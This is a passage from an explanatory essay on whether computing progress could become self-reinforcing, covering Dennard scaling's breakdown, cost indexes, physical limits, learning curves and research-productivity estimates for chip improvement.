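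Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research hours and spending grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips, which would put *m* between 1 and 2. In a footnote, he credits Carl Shulman with observing that Intel doesn't employ 343 million people. This comparison between effort and chip power is his best evidence for explosive growth, though it is rough and covers only one company. Economists later measured the effort behind Moore's law in more detail.

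Even a low *m* is not enough if some of the work can't speed up. Suppose that six of the 18 months are spent building equipment and testing materials, which take as long however fast the researchers think. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching a minimum of six. Ten doublings take seven years, compared with 15 at the old pace and just under three in the original thought experiment. Progress would be much faster, but it would settle into ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky acknowledges that fast thinkers would also need fast tools and instruments. He expects that a sufficiently capable AI could first improve its own software or obtain more computers, without waiting for new factories.

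### The strength of the feedback

Yudkowsky compares the problem to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. Fermi's team reached an average of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came from delayed decays. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. Fermi could increase the reaction safely because he had calculated these effects beforehand from what physicists knew about uranium.

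Nobody had comparable knowledge of research on computers. Kurzweil, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky could work out what would follow from a given strength of feedback, but they had to assume the strength itself, which is the main weakness of their models. If Kurzweil's equations are correct, a steady two-year doubling means that the product *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.35. But the same calculation would give 0.35 for the invented industry where computers are of no use in designing chips, so the doubling rate alone doesn't show how strong the feedback is.

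Another of Moravec's models, which Sandberg describes, makes the problem worse for forecasters. In it, human researchers raise computing power at a constant percentage rate, and computers add to their work in proportion to their own power. Suppose people alone would double computing power every two years, and computers initially contribute 1 percent as much as people do. The doubling time is then 1.98 years at first, which no historical record could distinguish from 2. Yet if the work never gets harder, computing power becomes infinite 13 years later. If the initial contribution is a thousand times smaller, this takes 33 years.

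Evidence from other fields depends on how one measures progress. Princeton CITP found that computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Measured in rating points, returns appear to diminish sharply. On the Elo scale used in chess, however, a 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a 200-point lead means odds of 3.2 to 1. A steady rise in points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Faster computers were also only part of the cause. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program rated about 500 points higher while running on a fifth of the computing power.

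Kurzweil's *W* has the same problem, because knowledge of how to build computers has no natural unit. Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down its assumed returns to research and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. For computer hardware, the most useful observation is how much more research each doubling took than the one before.

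## 2004 to 2020: processor speeds level off and costs fall more slowly

For thirty years, each new generation of transistors was smaller and faster than the last. Transistors kept shrinking after the early 2000s, but processors stopped speeding up at the old pace. In 2005 the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's pointed out that if the trend before 2003 had continued, desktop processors would have reached 10 gigahertz, or ten billion clock ticks a second. Intel's ran at 3.4 gigahertz, and the company had delayed and then abandoned a 4-gigahertz chip.

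### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling only works if engineers lower the voltage whenever they shrink the transistor, and for about ten years they did. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) shows that the supply voltage of microprocessors from the mid-1990s was roughly 10 volts per micrometre of feature size. That gives 1.3 volts for the 0.13-micrometre generation, which Intel reached in 2001. After that the voltage fell much more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts it at about 0.7 volts some twenty years later.

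The obstacle was the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through because some electrons always have enough heat energy to get across. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, the gate voltage has to drop by 60 millivolts to cut this leakage tenfold. That figure depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't improve it. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) puts the figure at about 100 millivolts for hot, working chips.

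Dennard's rule would lower a transistor's threshold voltage from 300 millivolts to 210 in the next generation and 147 in the one after. If leakage rises tenfold for every 100-millivolt drop in the threshold, it would rise about eightfold in the first step and fourfold in the second, or about 34-fold in all. Engineers could instead keep the threshold fixed and lower only the supply voltage, but the transistor would then switch more slowly, because its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

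Designers accepted some leakage because a lower threshold let them use a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which saved energy every time a transistor switched. Beyond some point, the extra leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at a leakage of about 30 percent of the power used for switching, although anything from 20 to 100 percent is nearly as good. A Pentium 4-era article in the computing magazine ACM Queue similarly predicted that voltages would stop falling once leakage reached about half of total power. By the early 2000s, the fastest chips had reached the point where a lower threshold no longer helped.

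Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate. The Shape of Code reports that this leak became significant when the layer was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers introduced a new insulator based on hafnium oxide, which lets the gate control the transistor equally well through a thicker layer. This solved the insulation problem but did not address the threshold.

With the voltage fixed, shrinking the transistors made chips hotter. Dennard and colleagues calculated that if speed still rose by a factor of 1.4 per generation, power per unit of area would double each time. Air cooling could not handle this increase, because processors were already close to its limit of about 130 watts, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

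Chips had come so close to the limit on heat because designers had raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allows. Clock speeds doubled with each generation, while the transistors themselves became only about 1.4 times as fast. Most of the remaining gain came from splitting each instruction into shorter steps, like an assembly line with more stations. As a result, Horowitz and colleagues found, power per unit of area rose 30-fold between the mid-1980s and 2005. Part of the speed growth of the 1990s therefore depended on chips producing more heat per unit of area, which could not have continued indefinitely even if voltages had kept falling.

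### More processors instead of faster ones

Designers still had twice as many transistors with each generation. They began to put several complete processors, called cores, on one chip and run each at a moderate speed. This saves energy because the power a core uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage.

A core running at 80 percent of its original speed and voltage uses 0.8 × 0.8², or 51 percent, of its original power. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed but can do 1.6 times as much work. Dennard and colleagues estimated that in two generations, designers could put four times as many cores on a chip and make each 32 percent faster without using more power. Total capacity would then rise 5.3-fold, compared with more than eightfold under the original Dennard scaling.

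The catch is that a program gains only if it can divide its work among the cores. ACM Queue contrasts this with the previous three decades, in which existing programs sped up on each new processor without any changes. If a share *p* of the work can be divided evenly among *n* cores and the rest has to run on one, the program speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*].

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. The table assumes that every core is as fast as the original processor, which is generous.

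| Share of the work that can be divided | 2 cores | 4 cores | 16 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 14 | 100 |

With two cores that each run at 80 percent of the speed of a single core, a program that can divide half of its work between them runs only 7 percent faster than on the single core, and one that can't divide any of it runs 20 percent slower. Weather models, graphics and neural networks divide well, since they repeat the same arithmetic on many numbers. Many other programs have long chains of steps in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

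The National Research Council warned in 2011 that chips with many cores would also reach a power limit within a few years. The later record fits this warning. According to *04 Technology*, a set of lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, processor performance on a standard set of programs that work with whole numbers improved by about 52 percent a year until around 2003, then by 23 percent, by 12 percent from 2011, and most recently by 3 to 4 percent. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 1.7 years to 3.3, then to 6, and then to around 20.

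### How much the fall in costs slowed

A processor that improves slowly can still become cheaper, so we can't tell from these figures what happened to cost. Three kinds of evidence about cost give different answers about how large the slowdown was and when it happened.

AI Impacts reported that the price of computing power halved only every 3 to 5 years between about 2011 and 2017. It calculated this by dividing the price of the cheapest hardware available by its theoretical top speed. The decline showed no sign of slowing further within those years, so the change of pace must have come earlier. This measure suits buyers who can choose any hardware and keep it busy, because a chip reaches its theoretical top speed only when every part of it is in use.

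The change is easy to miss in other data that AI Impacts examined. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, computing per dollar still grew tenfold every four years on average between 2000 and 2014, but most of that growth came in the earlier years, and it slowed sharply at the end. A list on Wikipedia shows a tenfold gain every three years from 1997 to 2015. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the last price on that list but could not, and the price was less than a tenth of any they could find.

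Economists' quality-adjusted price indexes give mixed evidence of a slowdown. Kenneth Flamm's indexes for 1974–95 show prices halving every 1.9 years, and in later work he and others argue that Moore's law has slowed. But the prices of Intel's consumer processors fell 42 percent a year between 2004 and 2013, which is a halving about every 1.3 years. If that figure already adjusts for quality, the price decline did not slow for these processors.

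Part of the difficulty is defining quality. A common method, hedonic regression, uses market prices to estimate how much buyers pay for features such as clock speed, then calculates what a fixed set of features would have cost in each year. Nordhaus objected that the features that matter change over time. For example, clock speed was a good guide to a processor's performance in 1995 but a much weaker one by 2010, when chips differed in their number of cores.

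Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, therefore followed Nordhaus and measured what computers could do. They matched processors' scores on a standard set of real programs with the chips' inflation-adjusted prices. Some scores measure how fast a computer finishes a single task, and others measure how much it gets done when running many copies of a task at once. They also included graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many small processors that manufacturers first designed for video games and later adapted for AI.

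The table shows how long the cost of computing took to halve. Coyle and Hampton label their rates as percentages, but these are changes in the base-10 logarithm, so their "9.0 percent" a year for 2005–15 is a fall of 19 percent a year. The last three rows combine processors and GPUs and differ in the share of all computing assigned to GPUs by the end.

| What they measured | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
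|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, many whole-number tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Processors, many floating-point tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Processors, one whole-number task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | No clear fall |
| Processors, one floating-point task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Cost rose |
| Processors, average of all four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| GPUs (from 2006) | | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
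| Both, with GPUs reaching 5% | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| Both, with GPUs reaching 45%, as in supercomputers | 1.6 years | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |
| Both, with GPUs reaching 50% | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computing kept falling fast, and that the fall slowed only from the mid-2010s. But their table shows an earlier slowdown. In every row with data for 2000–05, the halving time lengthened by at least three-quarters after 2005, whether or not they counted GPUs. In the last row, nearly all of the slowdown happened in 2005 rather than 2015.

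Their date fits a different measure, the amount of work that processors could do on many tasks at once regardless of price, which kept growing at its old rate until about 2015. Prices for cloud computing, in which customers rent time on a provider's machines, don't help to date the slowdown either, because Coyle and Hampton's series for Amazon's rental prices in Britain begins only in 2010. Those prices also fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the market, so they reflect Amazon's profit margins as well as its technology.

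The figures also have weaknesses that affect the later years most. The scores come mainly from high-end servers, and many of the prices come from websites that collect them from online shops or volunteers. Coyle and Hampton suggest that the cost of single floating-point tasks may have risen after 2015 because demand for such computing grew and chips were scarce during the pandemic. In that case, the rise is weak evidence about the technology.

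At these rates, GPU computing became about 70 times cheaper between 2006 and 2022, while a single whole-number task on an ordinary processor became about 5 times cheaper and a single floating-point task only twice as cheap. The comparison exaggerates the differences somewhat, because the GPU figures use theoretical top speeds and the others use real programs, but the differences are too large to explain away. Before 2004, almost all programs got faster and cheaper together. Afterwards, a program's gains depended on whether it could spread its work over thousands of small processors.

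### Had Moore's law ended?

People had announced the end of Moore's law many times by then. Hutcheson, for example, had predicted that transistors would stop getting cheaper by 2005, and L. B. Kish had titled a 2002 paper on noise in small circuits *End of Moore's Law*. Transistor counts were still doubling about every two years in 2021.

The forecast for leakage was also wrong. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put its share below 2 percent. Manufacturers had switched to transistors with a raised fin of silicon. The gate surrounds the fin on three sides, so it can shut off the current much more tightly. Ho and colleagues estimate that 80 billion transistors of the older type would leak 520 watts, while the same number with fins would leak a hundredth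 of a watt.

Optimists take such episodes as reason to expect more. Mark Bohr of Intel, whom Rambus quotes, accepted that Dennard's simple rules were no longer enough but said that "ours is a very inventive industry" and listed new transistor designs. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, also describes how engineers got around some supposed limits, but he says that continued shrinking now takes "increasingly heroic efforts". Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) go further in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, arguing that as shrinking nears its limits, gains will have to come from better software, algorithms and hardware design, and that these gains will be uneven, sporadic and subject to diminishing returns.

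The record of false alarms about the end of Moore's law is weaker evidence than it looks that future limits will be overcome. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that the threshold voltage could not shrink with everything else, and thirty years later that limit stopped the supply voltage from falling. Transistors with fins greatly reduced leakage, but the supply voltage never resumed its old rate of decline and clock speeds did not resume their rise. Confident extrapolations also failed, including the prediction of a 10-gigahertz processor, which never appeared.

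Much of the dispute is therefore about what "Moore's law" refers to. Transistor counts were still doubling in 2020, but the automatic gains in speed had ended around 2004. The cost of computing was also falling more slowly for nearly everyone, though the slowdown was much smaller for those who could use GPUs.

### Waiting for a successor to silicon

Kurzweil replies to such worries that a new paradigm will take over, as each one has before. According to the National Research Council, every change of technology from relays to chips made computing cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient at the same time. But these changes all took place between the 1940s and the early 1970s. Mainstream computers have used silicon chips ever since, so no new paradigm has taken over for half a century, even when processor speeds leveled off after 2004.

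A smaller change within silicon is the best example in support of the reply. In the early 1980s chips were overheating because their logic gates used power even when idle. The industry moved to a circuit design called CMOS, in which a gate uses power almost only while it switches. A gate spends about 1 percent of its time switching, so the National Research Council estimates that the change cut power more than 30-fold, which gave the industry another two decades of progress.

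Engineers had invented CMOS in 1963, some twenty years before manufacturers needed it, and manufacturers could make it in silicon with much the same methods as before. No such alternative was ready in 2004. The National Research Council pointed out in 2011 that many of the proposed replacements also work by controlling the flow of electrons over an energy barrier, so they would face their own power limits. Markov adds that the engineering difficulties of new technologies may reflect limits that nobody has identified yet.

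GPUs took over for the programs that suit them, and in 2006–15 their costs halved every 2.1 years, close to the old average. Kurzweil could therefore answer that they were the successor. But a GPU consists of the same silicon transistors as any other chip, with the same fixed voltage and leakage. It differs in devoting more of them to arithmetic, and that kind of improvement can't be repeated indefinitely, because once nearly all the transistors do arithmetic, few are left to convert.

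### How much room physics leaves

Several estimates of the physical limits to computing exist, and they are many orders of magnitude apart because they rule out different things. The best known comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on this scale, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value without the factor ln 2.) Switching a logic gate on a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, so it uses roughly 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum.

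Chips of the present type can't get close to this bound. A switch that used the minimum energy would make constant errors, because random heat motion would flip its bits. Ho and colleagues assume that a reliable switch needs 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and that one operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. They then add the energy for charging the wires, which is the larger problem on current chips. Sending a bit across a chip uses about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while a whole 16-bit operation uses about 150. Shrinking the transistors hardly helps, because the charge that a given length of wire holds barely changes with scale.

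They repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity from its plausible range and combined the values. Their central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, though the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, they converted both to 16-bit operations and found room for a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. The energy efficiency of GPUs had recently been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach the ceiling after about 21 years, in the mid-2040s. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) gave a similar date, estimating that chips would reach their scaling limits in 30 to 40 years.

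This ceiling on energy efficiency would eventually limit how far the cost of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Even if future chips were free and 207 times as efficient, the same work would still cost about $15 in electricity at today's rates. The total cost could therefore fall at most about 2,200-fold, or 11 halvings, unless electricity got cheaper.

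The estimate does not cover computers that use only reversible operations, which Ho and colleagues leave out because they would require a very different kind of chip. Landauer's bound applies to operations that lose information. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that an operation that can be undone, such as swapping 0 and 1, need not release any heat in principle. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such operations are enough for any computation.

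Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run if it were limited only by the laws of physics, not by engineering. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, so it can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations per second. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy gives *E* = *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which sets a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise this limit, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

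| Limit | What it rules out | Distance from current technology | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for present-type chips (Ho and colleagues) | More efficient chips of the current kind | 207-fold | 8 |
| Landauer's bound at room temperature | Erasing bits with less heat | 35,000- to 35-million-fold | 15 to 25 |
| Lloyd's limit | Any faster computer of the same mass | 10³³-fold | 110 |

The last distance is Tegmark's figure for the technology of 2017. Covering it would take about 220 years at two years per doubling, which is why he thinks physics leaves an enormous amount of room. He is right, but we can't infer from a physical limit how fast anyone will approach it. Airliners fly at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics leaves them room for 20 doublings of speed, yet they are no faster than they were in the 1960s.

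The pace of progress depends on what the next few steps cost and whether anyone knows how to take them. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the physical limits he calculated, and he calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". A computer at those limits would have to turn its entire mass into usable energy and control every particle in it. Clock speeds levelled off around 2004 because transistors leaked electrons at a few tenths of a volt, when nearly all of Tegmark's 110 doublings were still to come.

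## 2007 to 2020: economists test what drives the doubling

Since the distance to the limits of physics doesn't determine how fast computing improves, economists have tested three other explanations: that costs fall simply as time passes, that they fall as companies make more chips, and that they fall as companies do more research. All three fit the past fairly well, but they predict different futures. Suppose chip sales stopped growing for ten years while research budgets kept rising. If only time matters, the cost of a transistor would keep halving on schedule. If production matters, each halving would take longer than the last. If research matters, the pace would depend on how fast the budgets rose.

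### Learning by making chips

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. In symbols, Wright's law is

cost = *Bx*^(−*w*),

where *x* is the number of units made so far, *B* sets the level of cost and *w* sets how quickly it falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, which economists call a learning rate of 20 percent.

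The table compares two companies with this learning rate. Each has already made a million chips, and its latest chip cost $10. One makes another million every year, while the other doubles its cumulative output every year.

| Years from now | Cost with constant output | Cost with cumulative output doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 3 | $6.40 | $5.12 |
| 7 | $5.12 | $2.10 |
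| 15 | $4.10 | $0.35 |

The company with constant output learns just as much from each doubling, but its doublings take 1, 2, 4 and then 8 years. Under Wright's law, costs fall at a steady yearly rate only if production grows exponentially.

In chip factories, learning mostly means producing fewer faulty chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994) write in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as much as 90 percent of a new chip's output may be defective at first, and that experience can bring this below 10 percent. That change alone cuts the cost of a working chip to about a ninth.

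For years, economists put the learning rate for chips at 28 percent. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure through a government report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study, which relied on a bank's newsletter. The Commerce Department had simply compared average prices with total output for 1964–75.

Prices are a poor guide to costs because a new memory chip usually has one maker at first and up to 20 later, so profit margins shrink. In Irwin and Klenow's model of competition, if a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 1.8 percent, a company alone in the market charges 2.25 times its cost, while one with a tenth of the market charges 1.06 times its cost. The price would therefore fall by 53 percent even if learning did not lower costs at all. Irwin and Klenow used this relationship to work out costs from prices and market shares for 32 firms that sold DRAM chips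 between 1974 and 1992.

Learning rates ranged from 10 to 27 percent for different chips and averaged 20 percent. After ten doublings of output, the old figure of 28 percent would leave the cost at just over a third of what it would be at the new average. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* reports that learning effects in DRAM are smaller still after allowing for firms that make several products at once.

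A company learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a competitor made, whether or not the competitor was in the same country. The economists Goldberg and Juhász also find that learning crosses borders, and suggest that customers and suppliers who deal with several chip makers help to spread it.

Irwin and Klenow found that this experience carried over to the next generation of chips in only two of seven generations, and even there the evidence was marginal. Learning therefore explains why a given chip gets cheaper while companies are making it, but it explains much less well why a denser chip replaces it every three years. Flamm leaves learning out of his analysis of long-term chip prices and assumes that the share of chips that work is fixed for each generation.

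*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes learning to engineers' deliberate work to raise the share of good chips, rather than treating it as an automatic by-product of production. If this is right, part of the apparent effect of production is due to research.

### Production or time?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with a steady exponential fall in cost over time and with four other formulas. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted every formula to the data up to a chosen year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for other starting years.

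Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time trend was almost as good. The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why this could happen. Suppose that cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially:

cost = *C*e^(−*mt*) and *x* = *A*e^(*gt*).

The second equation gives *t* = ln(*x*/*A*)/*g*. Putting this into the first gives

cost = *C*(*x*/*A*)^(−*m*/*g*),

which is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. For example, if cumulative production doubles every year and cost halves every two years, *w* is 0.5, and the data show a learning rate of 29 percent. They would show this rate even if nobody had learned anything from production.

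Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and that the measured values of *w* were close to *m*/*g*. They also tried a formula by Nordhaus that combines time and production. It fitted past costs well but forecast later ones so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When production grows so steadily over time, you can't tell from the data how much each contributed to the fall in costs.

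A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), likewise found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage over Moore's law. Their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. A drawback of Wright's law is that forecasters must also predict production, because the law gives the cost at a given level of production.

### The error in a ten-year forecast

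Even without knowing what causes a trend, a forecaster can measure how reliable such trends have been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies using a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, their basic model is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*),

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. This differs from drawing a straight line through the data. If a shortage pushes the price 20 percent above the trend, a straight line predicts that the price will return to it. In a random walk, every later price is also expected to be 20 percent higher.

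Errors therefore accumulate. With *m* years of past changes and a forecast *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error in *y* is roughly

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having estimated the trend imperfectly. Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors were larger than this, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Allowing for this pattern roughly doubles the squared error.

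The table applies the full version of their formula to their figures for transistors and DRAM, assuming about 37 years of past data. The ranges should contain the actual result 95 percent of the time.

| Technology | Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 10 | 150-fold | 15- to 1,500-fold |
| Transistors | 20 | 22,000-fold | 590- to 820,000-fold |
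| DRAM | 10 | 90-fold | 2- to 3,500-fold |
| DRAM | 20 | 8,100-fold | 26- to 2.6-million-fold |

A forecast of the cost of transistors can thus easily be wrong by a factor of three after ten years and a factor of six after twenty. At the less likely ends of the range, the errors are factors of about 10 and 37. The ten-year range corresponds to halving times from just under one year to 2.6 years, so the model does predict continued rapid progress, but how much cheaper transistors will be remains uncertain.

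DRAM is less predictable because its price has been more erratic. In data Flamm cites, the price fell 12 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and then 64 percent a year for the next three years. More generally, Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks.

Their test may make technology look a little too predictable. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. A large change of pace can also cause errors outside the model's expected range. Someone in 1985 who projected Nordhaus's trend from the previous ten years would have underestimated the next ten years' progress by a factor of about 190. Even if computing were as erratic as DRAM, the model's 95 percent range for such a forecast would only cover errors up to a factor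 of about 90.

Shorter forecasts have done better. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a study that fitted an exponential trend to transistor counts up to 2014. The actual counts for 2014–18 all fell within the predicted range, although that period covers only two doublings.

### Eighteen times as much research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research the doubling had required, because neither time nor production directly accounts for the people who develop new chips. They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world, and divided the total by the average earnings of American men with a college degree. If a company's research budget and graduate earnings both double, this measure of research effort stays the same.

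Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each unit of effort therefore produced an eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report the same 18-fold rise in the published version.

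So the steady line on the chart came from a growing effort. The real industry resembles the hypothetical one that kept halving its costs by hiring more engineers, but its effort grew more slowly, at about 7 percent a year.

The size of the increase depends on whose research counts. Much of chip companies' research spending is unrelated to packing transistors more tightly. In 1970, three-quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculated several alternative estimates of the increase, using patents to estimate the relevant share of each company's research. The last column of the table divides the growth in effort evenly among the 21.5 doublings in those 43 years.

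| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Halving time of research productivity | Extra effort for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share that patents suggest is relevant | 8-fold | 14.5 years | 10% |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 12.3 years | 12% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years | 14% |
| All research by specialist chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 9.1 years | 16% |
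| Intel alone, relevant share only | 347-fold | 5.1 years | 31% |

Intel's 347-fold increase is misleading because most of it reflects the company's growth into a large firm. In 1971 Intel was only three years old and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research. The eightfold estimate is a more serious alternative because it excludes more of the work on unrelated products, although it uses patents to divide up research budgets, which is a crude method.

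Missing data could also exaggerate the rise. If the records leave out research by forgotten companies of the early 1970s, the starting level is too low. Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor to reduce this error, but acknowledge some of it may remain. However, the records would have to omit 94 percent of the research in 1971 to make constant research look like an 18-fold rise.

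Another objection is that the result depends on how progress is defined. If progress is measured in transistors added to a chip instead of percentage growth, each unit of research effort achieved about 165,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentage growth is the right measure for a claim about repeated doubling, but a fall in research productivity by that measure does not show that researchers had become less capable or had run out of ideas.

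### What would have happened without the extra researchers

Bloom and colleagues explain their results with a model in which growth depends on both the research effort and the level that the technology has already reached:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *αA*^(−*β*)*S*.

Here *A* is the number of transistors on a chip, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly progress becomes harder. *A* grows at a constant rate only if *S* rises just fast enough to offset the fall in *A*^(−*β*), so the growth rate of *A* equals the growth rate of *S* divided by *β*. If transistor counts grow at a logarithmic rate of 35 percent a year and research effort grows at about 7 percent, *β* is 0.2.

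The model also gives an estimate of what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. With *S* constant and a starting growth rate of 0.35, the solution is

*A* = *A*₀(1 + 0.07*t*)⁵.

After 43 years, *A* would have risen about a thousandfold, or ten doublings instead of 21.5. Chips in 2014 would have had roughly as many transistors as chips actually had in 1991, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years. On these assumptions, the growth in research accounts for over half of the doublings.

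The comparison assumes that research caused the doublings. Research effort rose smoothly over time, as production did, so Sahal's problem applies here too. In principle, the industry could have doubled its transistor counts on schedule with far fewer researchers and wasted the rest of its budget. That seems unlikely, since competing companies had good reason to cut useless research, but some duplication is plausible. Bloom and colleagues tried a version in which doubling the effort yields only 68 percent more research. Productivity then falls by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8, and the industry would have managed 11 or 12 doublings with constant effort.

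The extra research also doesn't rule out self-reinforcement through sales, since Bloom and colleagues suggest that research budgets grew because so many industries wanted better chips. But the feedback from computers to chip design was clearly not enough on its own to sustain the doubling. Engineers had ever faster computers throughout this period, yet each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before.

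### If chips could do the research

The same figures look very different if the chips themselves can supply the extra effort. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled only about four times. The rounded value *β* = 0.2 implies that each doubling took about 1.15 times as much work as the last (2^0.2).

By this measure, chips had unusually mild diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues estimated *β* at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and at between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so much, not because progress became harder especially fast.

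Yudkowsky's thought experiment can be repeated with the rising difficulty of chip research estimated from data. If chips could do all the work of chip researchers, and twice as many transistors for the same money did twice as much research, each doubling would take 1.15/2, or 57.5 percent, as long as the last. If the first took two years, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 5 months, and all the doublings together would take 4.7 years.

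Even much weaker feedback could matter. If each doubling of computing power added just 15 percent to the industry's research capacity, transistor counts would keep doubling every two years without any new hiring. A larger gain would shorten the doubling time.

Bloom and colleagues count spending on laboratory computers, but they adjust it for wages, not for the fall in the price of computing. Their measure of research effort therefore excludes the gains from faster machines, and the difficulty of the research must have risen by more than 15 percent per doubling. Suppose that doubling the computing power of every research team, with the same staff, raises its output by 23 percent. Each doubling of transistor counts then brought 23 percent more research output through better computers and about 10 percent more through extra staff. Together, these imply that the work required grew by 35 percent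 per doubling.

The table shows how this and two other changes affect the calculation. In every case, chips take over all the research at the start.

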